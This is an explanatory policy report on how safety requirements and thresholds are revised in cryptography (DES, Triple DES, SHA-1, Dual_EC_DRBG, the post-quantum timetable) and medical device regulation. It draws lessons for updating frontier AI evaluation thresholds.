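# How safety requirements are kept current in cryptography, aviation software and medical devices, and what would work for frontier AI evaluation thresholds

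## Where safety requirements are written and why they go out of date

A safety requirement is a condition that a product, process or developer must satisfy. It may come from a law, an agency's guidance or a technical standard. Many requirements have a threshold, a measured level at which the requirement begins to apply or a further safeguard becomes necessary. People write requirements using what they know at the time, so the requirements can go out of date as attackers improve, engineers change their methods and manufacturers change their products. The fields of cryptography, aviation software and medical devices have had decades to develop ways to retire old requirements and introduce new ones, while thresholds for advanced AI are only a few years old.

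The time available to replace an outdated standard or test differs greatly between these fields. In December 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set an end date of 31 December 2030 for SHA-1, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had far less time with Zero Energy, a simulated computer network on which it tests whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack without human help. AISI built Zero Energy after April 2026 as its hardest test of that kind. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The test did separate the two models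 from an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, but it cannot show how much harder a network either of the two could defeat.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of serious misbehaviour by the model itself. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), above which an AI rule applies.

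### The layers of rules

In the United States, a requirement can be written in a statute, a regulation, agency guidance, a consensus standard or a list of tests, and different people can change each.

Only Congress can change a statute, and it has no set timetable for doing so. In 1990 it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to regulate how manufacturers design medical devices, after findings that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls. FDA issued rules under this authority in 1996, according to its *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024).

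Those 1996 rules were a regulation, which is binding law that an agency writes under a statute. The agency can amend a regulation without going back to Congress, but it usually has to follow a public procedure that takes a year or more. Guidance explains how an agency reads the law or what evidence it will accept. Because guidance is not binding, the agency can generally revise it without that procedure. After researchers announced a serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005, NIST took about a year to advise users to move to newer algorithms for digital signatures.

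Committees of industry representatives, regulators and outside experts write consensus standards, which regulators may then accept. The main standard for quality management at medical device makers is ISO 13485, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO typically reviews its standards every five years, according to RAPS's *Insights on Upcoming Revisions to ISO 13485*, but a review does not always produce a new edition. ISO 13485 first appeared in 1996, and new editions followed in 2003 and 2016.

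Lists of tests are the easiest to change because the body that runs the tests can often replace them on its own authority. This allowed AISI to build a series of harder simulated networks within eight months.

A document that can be revised quickly is of little use if a slower-changing one above it already specifies the detail. An agency that names a particular test in a regulation has to amend the regulation to replace the test. If the regulation asks only for adequate testing and the agency lists its tests in guidance, it can replace a test quickly but will find it harder to make a reluctant company run that test and no other.

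### Notice and comment

US agencies make regulations through a public procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone may send comments, and the agency must respond to them when it issues the final rule. *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that agencies may skip the proposal in certain circumstances to save time.

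Estimates of how long rulemaking takes differ, partly because analysts start counting at different points. A 2009 GAO review of 16 rules found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted from a rule's first listing on the regulatory agenda and found that economically significant rules took about two and a half years, as Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reported. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that a few very slow cases give a misleading impression. It gives a median of 401 days from initial notice to final publication, and 46 percent of the rules it counted took less than a year from proposal.

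The longer counts are probably more useful for safety requirements. Cato's figure leaves out the work an agency does before the proposal to find out what is wrong with the old rule, which can take a long time. It also leaves out the time between the final text and the date companies must comply.

That interval can last as long as the rulemaking. FDA proposed its latest revision of the device quality rules in February 2022 and closed the comment period in May. It received fewer than 100 submissions, and almost all the comments supported the aim. Even so, the agency didn't publish the final rule until February 2024, and the rule took effect in February 2026, four years after it was proposed.

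### Why a citation stays with one edition

FDA made that revision mainly by citing ISO 13485 instead of writing out the requirements. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and it gives a privately written standard the force of law. Such a citation covers only one edition. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) excludes future revisions, and the current text in the eCFR, its online version, requires the agency to state the date and edition. FDA cited the 2016 edition, so if ISO publishes a new one, US law will still require the 2016 text until FDA evaluates the changes and amends its rule.

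The restriction is justified because without it, a private committee could change the law by publishing a new edition, and the public would have no chance to comment through the agency. But it also means that a regulation can rely on an old edition on the day it takes effect. The edition FDA cited was almost ten years old by February 2026, and it was still current only because ISO had declined to change the standard, a decision reported in BioWorld's *FDA dodges QMSR bullet as ISO rejects changes to 13485*.

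*Adoption of Recommendations* (2012), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, describes several ways agencies have reduced the problem. Some do not penalise a company for following a newer edition of a standard if they judge it at least equivalent to the old one. Others use direct final rulemaking, in which the agency immediately publishes an uncontroversial update as a final rule and withdraws it if someone raises a serious objection. The Conference encouraged both practices and asked Congress to consider a faster procedure for updating citations. It also warned agencies against avoiding the problem by moving citations into guidance, and said that an agency that wants to make a standard mandatory should cite it in a regulation.

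### Four causes of obsolescence

Requirements go out of date for different reasons, and the reason affects what the repair should be.

Sometimes attackers improve while the product stays the same. SHA-1 has not changed since 1995, but cryptanalysts have found better ways to attack it. Careful maintenance by the manufacturer does not fix this, so users have to switch to a different hash function.

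Requirements can also go out of date because engineering methods change. Suppose a rule for checking software was written for handwritten code, and engineers then begin to generate code from graphical models. The rule may still be sound for handwritten code, but nobody has settled what counts as adequate evidence for the new method, so regulators mainly have to add to the rule rather than retire it.

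A product or its use can change after approval. Clinical trials follow a fairly small and healthy group of adults, but once a drug is on the market, doctors prescribe it to much more varied patients and sometimes for purposes the trials never covered. A software manufacturer can change the product itself by sending out an update long after the regulator examined the original.

Finally, a test can stop measuring what it was designed to measure. In AI, this commonly happens through saturation, when models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Solaiman et al., 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. Saturation can make a threshold impossible to apply. When a version of Anthropic's model Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, Anthropic classified the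 result as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. The threshold itself may still be right, in which case the developer only needs a better test.

### How rarely agencies plan for revision

Safety rules predictably go out of date. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that schedule the revision of their rules in advance and found few. Their definition of planned adaptation was demanding: the government had to have committed beforehand to re-evaluating an existing policy from scratch, and someone had to make a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation.

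The researchers collected 32 federal initiatives that reportedly had some connection with revising rules, most of them in environment, health and safety. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had gone ahead and changed anything of substance. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In the remaining initiatives, some agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence on their effects, while others had gathered evidence but not changed the rules. The highway safety agency, for example, produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used the studies to change a rule.

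Five programmes qualified: the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) air quality standards, aircraft safety certification, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and two sets of nutrition standards, one for people and one for animals. The air quality programme is the fullest example. The law requires EPA to review the science behind each standard every five years, and outside scientists check the agency's summary of the evidence before its policy officials decide whether to change anything. EPA has often missed this deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. Even so, the reviews changed what the agency measures. It first regulated the total quantity of suspended particles, then particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked the harm to smaller and smaller particles.

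The share among ordinary US regulatory programmes is presumably lower than five out of 32, because McCray and his co-authors were looking for initiatives that sounded like rule revision. They found candidates partly by asking lawyers and officials for suggestions, and they call the survey preliminary. They also count drug monitoring as a weak case, because doctors had little incentive to report side effects.

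Two of their observations seem more important than the count. Agencies had not adopted planned adaptation by choice; Congress, for instance, imposed the air quality reviews on EPA. All five programmes also separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. Crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, for example, work independently of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies the aircraft. Oye and Petersen later helped plan a conference that applied the idea to other fields, including driverless cars and synthetic biology. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) records its sessions.

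### Five questions for comparing cases

The same five questions can be put to a cryptographic algorithm, an aircraft rule, a medical device or an AI threshold.

- How long is the update lag? The lag runs from the first credible warning that a requirement is inadequate to the date on which its replacement becomes enforceable. For device design it was at least six years, counting from the 1990 statute. The decade between the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 and its adoption in US law is a different matter, because FDA considered its old rules effective throughout.

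- Who can make the change? It may be one official, an agency after public comment, a committee or a legislature. It also matters whether the same people assess the evidence and take the decision.

- How much notice do users get? Device makers had two years between FDA's final rule and its effective date. Companies that sell cryptographic products with SHA-1 got eight, and a NIST scientist still urged them to submit replacements early, because a backlog often builds up before a deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030*. Long notice makes for an orderly change and also keeps the weakness in use for longer.

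- What happens to products already approved? Grandfathering means letting an existing product stay under the rules that were in force when the regulator approved it. This protects manufacturers and buyers who relied on the approval, but an old weakness can then survive for as long as the product does. NIST (2022) chose otherwise for SHA-1: after 2030 it will move any validated cryptographic module that has SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to a historical list.

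- What does a needless change cost? McCray and colleagues take this worry seriously. A rule is harder to enforce if companies think the agency may soon soften it, and officials told them that money for re-examining old rules would have to come out of thin budgets for writing new ones. They also speculate that firms may prefer a poor rule that stays put to one that keeps changing and upsets their plans. The cost depends heavily on how far the new requirement departs from the old. FDA judged ISO 13485 substantially similar to its existing rules and put the cost of switching at about $8 million a year, against savings of about $540 million, largely because manufacturers would no longer have to comply with two overlapping sets of requirements.

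## NIST's status labels and end dates for cryptographic algorithms

NIST retires a cryptographic algorithm by announcing an end date, usually years ahead, and giving each use of the algorithm a status label until then. It set the 2030 end date for SHA-1 this way. The system is based mainly on two NIST publications. *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57) covers how strong protection has to be, and SP 800-131A lists the current status of each algorithm. Both are for federal agencies that protect sensitive but unclassified information, and other organisations can choose to follow them.

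### Security strength in bits

An encryption algorithm scrambles data using a key, which is a secret string of bits. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try the possible keys one by one. An algorithm has a security strength of n bits if breaking it takes about 2ⁿ operations. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* gives the average as half of that, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ trial encryptions, because the right key turns up, on average, halfway through the search.

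Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key. An attacker with a billion machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would get through every 56-bit key in less than a tenth of a second and every 80-bit key in two weeks. At 112 bits the search would take about 165 million years, and at 128 bits about 11 trillion.

An algorithm's strength in bits is often lower than the length of its key, because attackers know shortcuts. RSA, a widely used algorithm for digital signatures and key exchange, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, and the best factoring methods are much faster than trying every key. An RSA key therefore needs 2,048 bits to provide 112 bits of strength. Elliptic-curve algorithms do the same jobs with different mathematics, and their keys need only about twice as many bits as the strength they provide.

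A system is also only as strong as its weakest component. Barker and Barker (2025), in a draft revision of *Recommendation for Key Management*, give the example of a 256-bit key encrypted with a 128-bit cipher. Anything protected with that key has only 128 bits of security. They warn that people often break the rules for generating and handling keys, so real systems may be somewhat weaker than their official ratings.

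### Required levels and the algorithms that meet them

SP 800-57 has traditionally used this measure to set a minimum strength for each period of years and, separately, to rate each algorithm and key length. The table below combines the ratings from NIST's 2020 edition with the periods in *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012), a copy of an earlier edition's timetable. The ciphers in the second column are symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the main one in use today.

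| Security strength | Symmetric cipher | RSA key (bits) | Elliptic-curve key (bits) | Status for new protection, 2012 timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits or less | Two-key Triple DES | 1,024 | 160–223 | Acceptable through 2010, deprecated 2011–2013, disallowed from 2014 |
| 112 bits | Three-key Triple DES | 2,048 | 224–255 | Acceptable through 2030, disallowed from 2031 |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 | 256–383 | Acceptable, no end date |
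| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 | 384–511 | Acceptable, no end date |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 | 512 or more | Acceptable, no end date |

NIST can change the minimum security strength without changing the strength ratings of individual algorithms, and vice versa. When it raised the minimum from 80 to 112 bits in 2014, everything rated below 112 bits lost its approval for protecting new data, and NIST did not have to make a case against each algorithm. SKIPJACK, a cipher the government had approved earlier, was among those disallowed. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019), the current edition of SP 800-131A, gives the cipher's 80-bit strength as the only reason. RSA users could keep the algorithm by moving to longer keys.

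NIST can also change an algorithm's rating without changing the minimum. It describes the ratings as estimates based on currently known attacks, and it can lower one when researchers find a better attack. It has lowered SHA-1's rating for digital signatures to below 80 bits.

This arrangement works only if a single number fairly summarizes an algorithm's security, and quantum computers have put that in doubt. A 15,360-bit RSA key is rated at 256 bits against ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could break it with relatively little effort. Barker and Barker's draft therefore adds five security categories, each defined by comparison with an attack on a familiar algorithm. Category 1, for example, requires an algorithm to be at least as hard to break as finding the key of a 128-bit block cipher, such as AES-128, by search. RSA and the elliptic-curve algorithms do not reach category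 1 at any key length.

The draft also removes the time periods from SP 800-57 and refers readers to SP 800-131A for them. This seems sensible, since dates in two documents can conflict. Triple DES's 112-bit rating implied that it could be used through 2030, but SP 800-131A ended its use for encryption seven years earlier.

### The four status labels

SP 800-131A uses four labels. Barker and Roginsky define them as follows in the 2019 edition:

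- Acceptable means that the algorithm and key length are safe to use, with no currently known security risk if the user follows the associated guidance.
- Deprecated means that people may still use the algorithm, but they must accept some risk.
- Disallowed means that nobody may use the algorithm to apply new protection, such as encrypting a file or signing a document.
- Legacy use means that people may use the algorithm only on material that somebody protected earlier, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature.

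NIST assigns each label to a particular use of an algorithm, so one algorithm can have two labels at once. Triple DES, for example, is now disallowed for encryption but has legacy-use status for decryption. Without this split, an agency that obeyed an end date would be unable to decrypt its own archives.

Legacy use is riskier for signatures than for encrypted files. If a cipher has become weak, an attacker who copied an encrypted file can read it whether or not the owner decrypts it again, so a ban on decryption would not protect the file. But an attacker can use a weak signature algorithm to forge a new document and pass it off as an old one. In their draft of the next edition, Barker and Roginsky (2024) advise software makers to treat such signatures as invalid by default, or at least display a warning. They allow a possible exception where other evidence, such as a well-protected log,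 shows that the signature existed before the algorithm lost its approval.

Deprecation leaves users to decide whether to keep using an algorithm. An organisation that finds the risk too high is supposed to treat the algorithm as disallowed, so those with the most to lose can stop using it early while the rest take longer. This is reasonable when the organisation that accepts the risk would also suffer the loss, but harder to defend when, say, a hospital accepts the risk on behalf of its patients. NIST can also attach conditions to the label. While Triple DES was deprecated, existing applications could keep encrypting with it but new ones could not.

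### Working out when to switch

An end date for an algorithm comes too late for data that must stay secret beyond it. In 2019, Barker and Roginsky gave the example of data that must stay secret for 15 years. NIST then planned to require 128 bits of security from the start of 2031. Data encrypted in 2019 would need protection until 2034, so 112 bits was already too weak for it, though still acceptable for other purposes.

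An organisation finds the last safe date for encrypting something by subtracting the period of secrecy from the algorithm's end date. For 15-year secrets and an end date of 31 December 2030, that gives the end of 2015. By December 2026, the same calculation rules out 112-bit encryption for data that must stay secret for more than about four years. Re-encrypting the data later with a stronger algorithm does not solve the problem, because an attacker may already have copied the weaker version and can wait to break it.

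A similar calculation shows how long a given increase in strength should last. Each doubling of the computing power available to attackers cancels out one bit of strength. If that power doubles every 18 months, the 32 bits between 80 and 112 last 32 × 1.5 = 48 years. Even an attacker with a thousand times the budget offsets only about ten bits, or 15 years.

On the same assumption, if 80 bits became inadequate at the start of 2014, 112 bits would become inadequate in 2062. NIST planned to retire 112-bit security about 31 years earlier. The margin presumably allows for better attacks and for data that must stay secret long after encryption.

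NIST can schedule for growth in hardware because it is fairly steady, but mathematical discoveries come irregularly. SHA-1 produces a 160-bit fingerprint, and without a shortcut an attacker would need about 2⁸⁰ operations to find a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. In 2005 a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang announced a method that needed about 2⁶⁹. This method reduced SHA-1's strength by 11 bits at once, as much as sixteen and a half years of hardware growth would have.

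### DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became a federal standard in 1977. It had a 56-bit key, and some cryptographers objected from the beginning that this was too short. The government reviewed the standard about every five years and reaffirmed it each time.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key by brute force in under three days. At the next review, in 1999, NIST still allowed DES, but only in older systems, and directed new ones to use Triple DES. It withdrew the standard in May 2005.

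The update lag for DES was about seven years if the 1998 machine counts as the first credible warning, and about 28 years if the early objections do. The later starting point seems fairer, because in the 1970s a machine that could search every key would have been very expensive and nobody had publicly built one. Even so, the regular reviews did little to retire DES. The agency could renew the standard at each review, and it did so four times. An end date instead requires whoever wants to keep the algorithm to make the case for it.

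### Triple DES

Triple DES applies DES three times with two or three different keys. It was a convenient replacement because it reused existing designs, and the three-key version met the 112-bit minimum strength. However, it processes data in blocks of only 64 bits, a weakness that the strength rating did not reflect.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent, of the French research institute Inria, demonstrated the consequences in August 2016 with an attack they named Sweet32. When a system encrypts many blocks with one key, two encrypted blocks eventually match by chance, which reveals information about the original data even if the attacker never finds the key. With 64-bit blocks, the chance of at least one match reaches roughly 40 percent after 2³² blocks, only about 34 gigabytes of data.

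In 2017, NIST announced that it would retire Triple DES and limited users of the three-key version to encrypting 2²⁰ blocks, about eight megabytes, with any one set of keys. At that limit, the chance that two encrypted blocks match is about one in 34 million. The limit removed most of the danger from Sweet32 for users who complied, years before the algorithm's end date.

In March 2019, NIST deprecated three-key Triple DES through 31 December 2023 and disallowed it for encryption after that (Barker and Roginsky, 2019). The disallowance took effect a little over seven years after the attack. NIST spent none of that time developing a replacement, because it had already approved AES in 2001.

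Triple DES was also the last approved cipher with a strength of 112 bits, so the move to 128 bits was complete for symmetric encryption in 2024, seven years ahead of the general timetable. The remaining work for 2031 mainly involves hash functions, which compute fingerprints of data.

### SHA-1

The 2005 attack on SHA-1 was theoretical at first because it required 2⁶⁹ operations, which was still a great deal of computing. NIST nevertheless told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for most digital signatures by the end of 2010, and later extended the deadline by three years.

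A signature is no stronger than the hash function used to make it, and SHA-1 provides less than 80 bits of security for this purpose. The wider move to 112 bits therefore meant that, from the start of 2014, agencies could generally no longer use SHA-1 to create signatures. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first actual collision, two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. By then, browser makers had begun to reject website certificates signed with SHA-1.

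The lag for signatures was almost nine years, though NIST's prohibition still came three years before anyone produced a collision. For SHA-1 as a whole, the lag will be almost 26 years, from February 2005 to the end of 2030. The delay was less dangerous than that figure suggests, because many of the remaining uses, such as checking that nobody has altered a message when both sides share a secret key, do not depend on collisions being hard to find. Barker and Barker still rate SHA-1 at 128 bits for these uses. NIST was right to treat these uses separately, although this also gave manufacturers a reason to keep SHA-1 in their products for another 17 years.

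### How well the mechanism works

The system's main advantage is the notice it gives. The 2012 timetable already included the move to 128 bits in 2031, so organisations had at least 18 years to plan for it. But in the 2019 edition, Barker and Roginsky gave users of non-standard versions of some key-exchange methods less than two years' notice.

Organisations do not necessarily use long notice well. In all three cases an approved alternative was available before or soon after the warning, so most of the delay came from replacing the old algorithm in running systems. Barker and Barker explain that this is slow because manufacturers have to build new cryptographic products and have them tested. Users then have to replace software libraries and sometimes hardware, and organisations that exchange data have to coordinate so that their systems can still communicate. NIST encourages designers to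 build systems in which an algorithm can be swapped without interrupting service, a property called cryptographic agility. If many systems had it, NIST could probably set much shorter deadlines.

NIST's end dates can also change. NIST extended the 80-bit level from 2010 to 2013 by adding a deprecated period, and it made the end date for Triple DES earlier. Barker and Barker accept such changes as part of the system, since a newly discovered weakness or an unexpected jump in computing power can lead to an earlier end date.

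The largest change concerns the 2030 date for public-key algorithms such as RSA. The original plan required users of 112-bit keys to move to 128 bits by 2031, and they would later have had to move again to algorithms that resist quantum computers. In the 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky proposed skipping the first move and only deprecating 112-bit keys after 2030. They argued that these keys did not seem to be in imminent danger and that two transitions would be wasteful. They would still require the move to 128 bits if an attack on 112-bit keys became practical.

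NIST's final timetable for the quantum transition, published in October 2026, deprecates the vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Ivezic (2026) notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the deprecation covers RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms at all approved key sizes. An organisation that moved early from 2,048-bit to 3,072-bit RSA has gained some protection against ordinary computers, but its new keys will be deprecated after 2030, just like the ones they replaced. NIST's decision to skip the intermediate move to larger keys was probably right for most users. But if NIST often skips steps, organisations will learn to wait until a deadline is close before spending money to meet it.

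NIST is slow to revise the documents themselves. It first published SP 800-131A in January 2011 and revised it in November 2015 and March 2019. It released the draft of the third revision in October 2024 and closed the comment period after about six weeks. The draft was still not final in mid-2026, and Encryption Consulting, a security firm, listed the 2019 edition as current.

The delay matters in practice because the 2019 edition leaves the move to 128 bits for a later revision and still permits agencies to encrypt data with AES in electronic codebook mode. This mode turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, which reveals patterns, a weakness cryptographers have known about for decades. The draft would disallow the mode for encrypting secret data as soon as NIST publishes the final version.

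NIST also has to update other guidance. Its guideline on TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites, dates from 2019. In November 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would revise the guideline to raise the minimum strength to 128 bits and to deprecate or disallow options in an older version of TLS that still rely on SHA-1. It had asked for comments in May and has not yet published a draft.

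The end date for the 224-bit hash functions, which provide 112 bits of strength against collisions, is less certain. The 2024 draft would disallow them for new protection after 31 December 2030, and NIST asked reviewers whether that date would be an unacceptable burden. Users had a little over six years left then. If the final version appears in 2027 with the same date, they will have less than four years from then.

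## Unplanned changes in cryptography: Dual_EC_DRBG and the December 2026 warnings

End dates work well when NIST can foresee a weakness years ahead, but sometimes it can't. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American classified systems, had apparently planted a weakness in one of NIST's standards. In December 2026, after AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography that people use today, NIST promised to replace a timetable it had published only 37 days earlier.

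### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a back door

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. They usually get these numbers from a deterministic random bit generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random secret into a long sequence of bits that looks random. An attacker who can predict the sequence can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

In June 2006 NIST approved four of these generators. Three used hash functions or block ciphers. The fourth, Dual_EC_DRBG, used elliptic curves and was about a thousand times slower than the others. The NSA had pushed for its inclusion.

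An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. An ordinary computer can easily calculate sP, the sum of s copies of a point P, but has no practical way to find s from only P and sP. NIST's standard specified two points, P and Q. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It computes sQ and outputs the x-coordinate of that point with the top 16 bits removed. It then computes sP and keeps the x-coordinate as its next secret.

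Suppose that whoever chose the two points also knows a number d for which P = dQ. They take one output and try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits, which gives them a short list of candidates for sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, whose x-coordinate is the generator's next secret. They use the next output to identify the right candidate, and can then predict everything the generator produces. The back door would work only for someone who knows d.

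Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated this at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They could not find d for the official points, so they chose their own Q, for which they knew d. They needed only 32 bytes of output to recover the generator's secret. They took care not to accuse NIST of planting a back door. That November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier publicised their work and advised people never to use the generator.

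### Six years without a response

NIST did nothing about the generator for six years, and reissued the standard in January 2012 with Dual_EC_DRBG still in it. On 5 September 2013, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica published reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness that the two Microsoft researchers found.

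NIST responded within days by strongly recommending that nobody use the generator and reopening the standard for public comment. Ten days later, RSA Security, which had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its widely used software library, told customers to switch. NIST published a draft without the generator in April 2014 and the final version in June 2015.

The formal revision therefore took 21 months, while the advisory took a few days. Most of the protection came from the advisory, since customers could act on it at once. But NIST's published standard still listed the generator until June 2015, so a supplier that wanted to keep using it could cite the standard. The slow procedure did have some value because it was public. People suspected that NSA had manipulated the standard in private, and a private revision would have been unlikely to restore their trust.

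The silence after 2007 is harder to excuse. The demonstration showed that a back door was possible but not that anyone had the key, and outsiders had no way to find out. An agency that waits for proof in such cases will probably wait until somebody leaks it. NIST's standard also included a method for users to generate their own points, which would have removed the danger. But products needed the official points for federal validation, so manufacturers had a strong reason not to generate their own.

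Many experts also assumed that nobody would choose such a slow generator, but RSA Security had adopted it in 2004. Reuters later reported that NSA had paid the company $10 million to make it the default. The company denied knowingly weakening its product.

NIST's dependence on NSA probably mattered most. NIST made the formal decision, but it relied heavily on the expertise of an agency with an interest in the outcome. A panel of outside advisers told NIST in 2014 that it needed more cryptographers of its own and had to be able to reject NSA's advice. NIST also had no rule requiring it to answer a published warning. If it had been required to reply to Shumow and Ferguson within, say, 90 days, it would have had to explain publicly why it was keeping a slow generator with a possible back door when the same document offered three faster ones.

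The delay did harm. Juniper Networks added Dual_EC_DRBG to its firewall software in 2008, a year after the warning, with its own choice of Q. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another, and Juniper didn't discover the change until December 2015. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, who later reconstructed the incident, found that anyone who knew the matching number could have decrypted private traffic passing through the firewalls.

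### The post-quantum timetable

Quantum computers threaten RSA and elliptic curves because both depend on problems with a hidden repeating pattern. For example, when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is four. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5, so finding the period makes it possible to factor 15. With the numbers in RSA keys, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the period. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find it efficiently by combining many powers at once so that the wrong answers largely cancel out. A similar method recovers the secret number s from the points P and sP on an elliptic curve. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough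 to do this to real keys.

Attackers can already store encrypted data and wait until they have a quantum computer able to decrypt it, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". In *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, Pogorelec (2026) gives medical records and government secrets as examples of data at risk.

NIST published its first post-quantum standards, for algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, in August 2024, and a draft timetable for the transition, IR 8547, in November. The draft would have deprecated only the 112-bit versions of RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms after 2030. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), the final version published on 27 October 2026, extends the deprecation to every key size but keeps the draft's 2035 date for disallowing the algorithms.

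By then the White House had set earlier dates for the most sensitive federal systems, in Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 and in memorandum M-26-15 from its Office of Management and Budget (OMB). NSA has a separate rule for national security systems, which include classified and military networks. The table shows the dates in force at the end of November 2026.

| Date | Requirement | Systems |
|---|---|---|
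| From 1 January 2027 | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems |
| By 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment (agreeing on a shared secret key) | Federal high-value assets, high-impact systems and other priority systems |
| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms deprecated | All users of NIST's standards |
| By 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum digital signatures | The same priority federal systems |
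| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms disallowed | All users of NIST's standards |

Press accounts of the order differ. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, says it moves the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that agencies still have until 2035 to finish and that the earlier dates cover only high-value and high-impact systems. Pogorelec's account agrees with theirs.

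Key establishment presumably comes first because attackers can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists, whereas they cannot forge signatures until then.

NIST warned that these dates "leave little margin", Coker (2026) reported in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*. By NIST's count, previous cryptographic transitions have taken 10 to 20 years, but the final timetable came just over four years before the first federal deadline and about nine years before the last.

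### What happened in December 2026

On 2 December NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately, citing quantum computing and recent discoveries by AI companies. NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office said jointly that day that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call. A mathematical cryptographer quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning from NSA "quite rare".

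NSA also told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, identify equipment that they cannot update and move web services to the current version of TLS. Matishak and Martin report that it suggested established algorithms with larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet run post-quantum algorithms. NIST had planned to let most users skip that step. The step is probably wasteful for an organisation that can migrate soon, but useful for one with old equipment.

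In its own statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to accelerate their migration "aggressively", starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also called for a fresh look at its projections of how long the older algorithms will remain adequate. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST promised to release a more aggressive timetable soon. As of 6 December, NIST had not done so, and the October dates still stood.

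NIST took almost two years to turn its draft timetable into a final report, then just over five weeks to conclude that the dates were probably too late. This shows that careful consultation gives little protection against new mathematics. It isn't necessarily a failure of the October report, because NIST had to plan around public knowledge. NIST can revise its own dates without rulemaking, but the White House controls the deadlines in the executive order.

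### Published lattice research and undisclosed findings

Much of the public confusion came from two pieces of AI-assisted research that became news in the same week.

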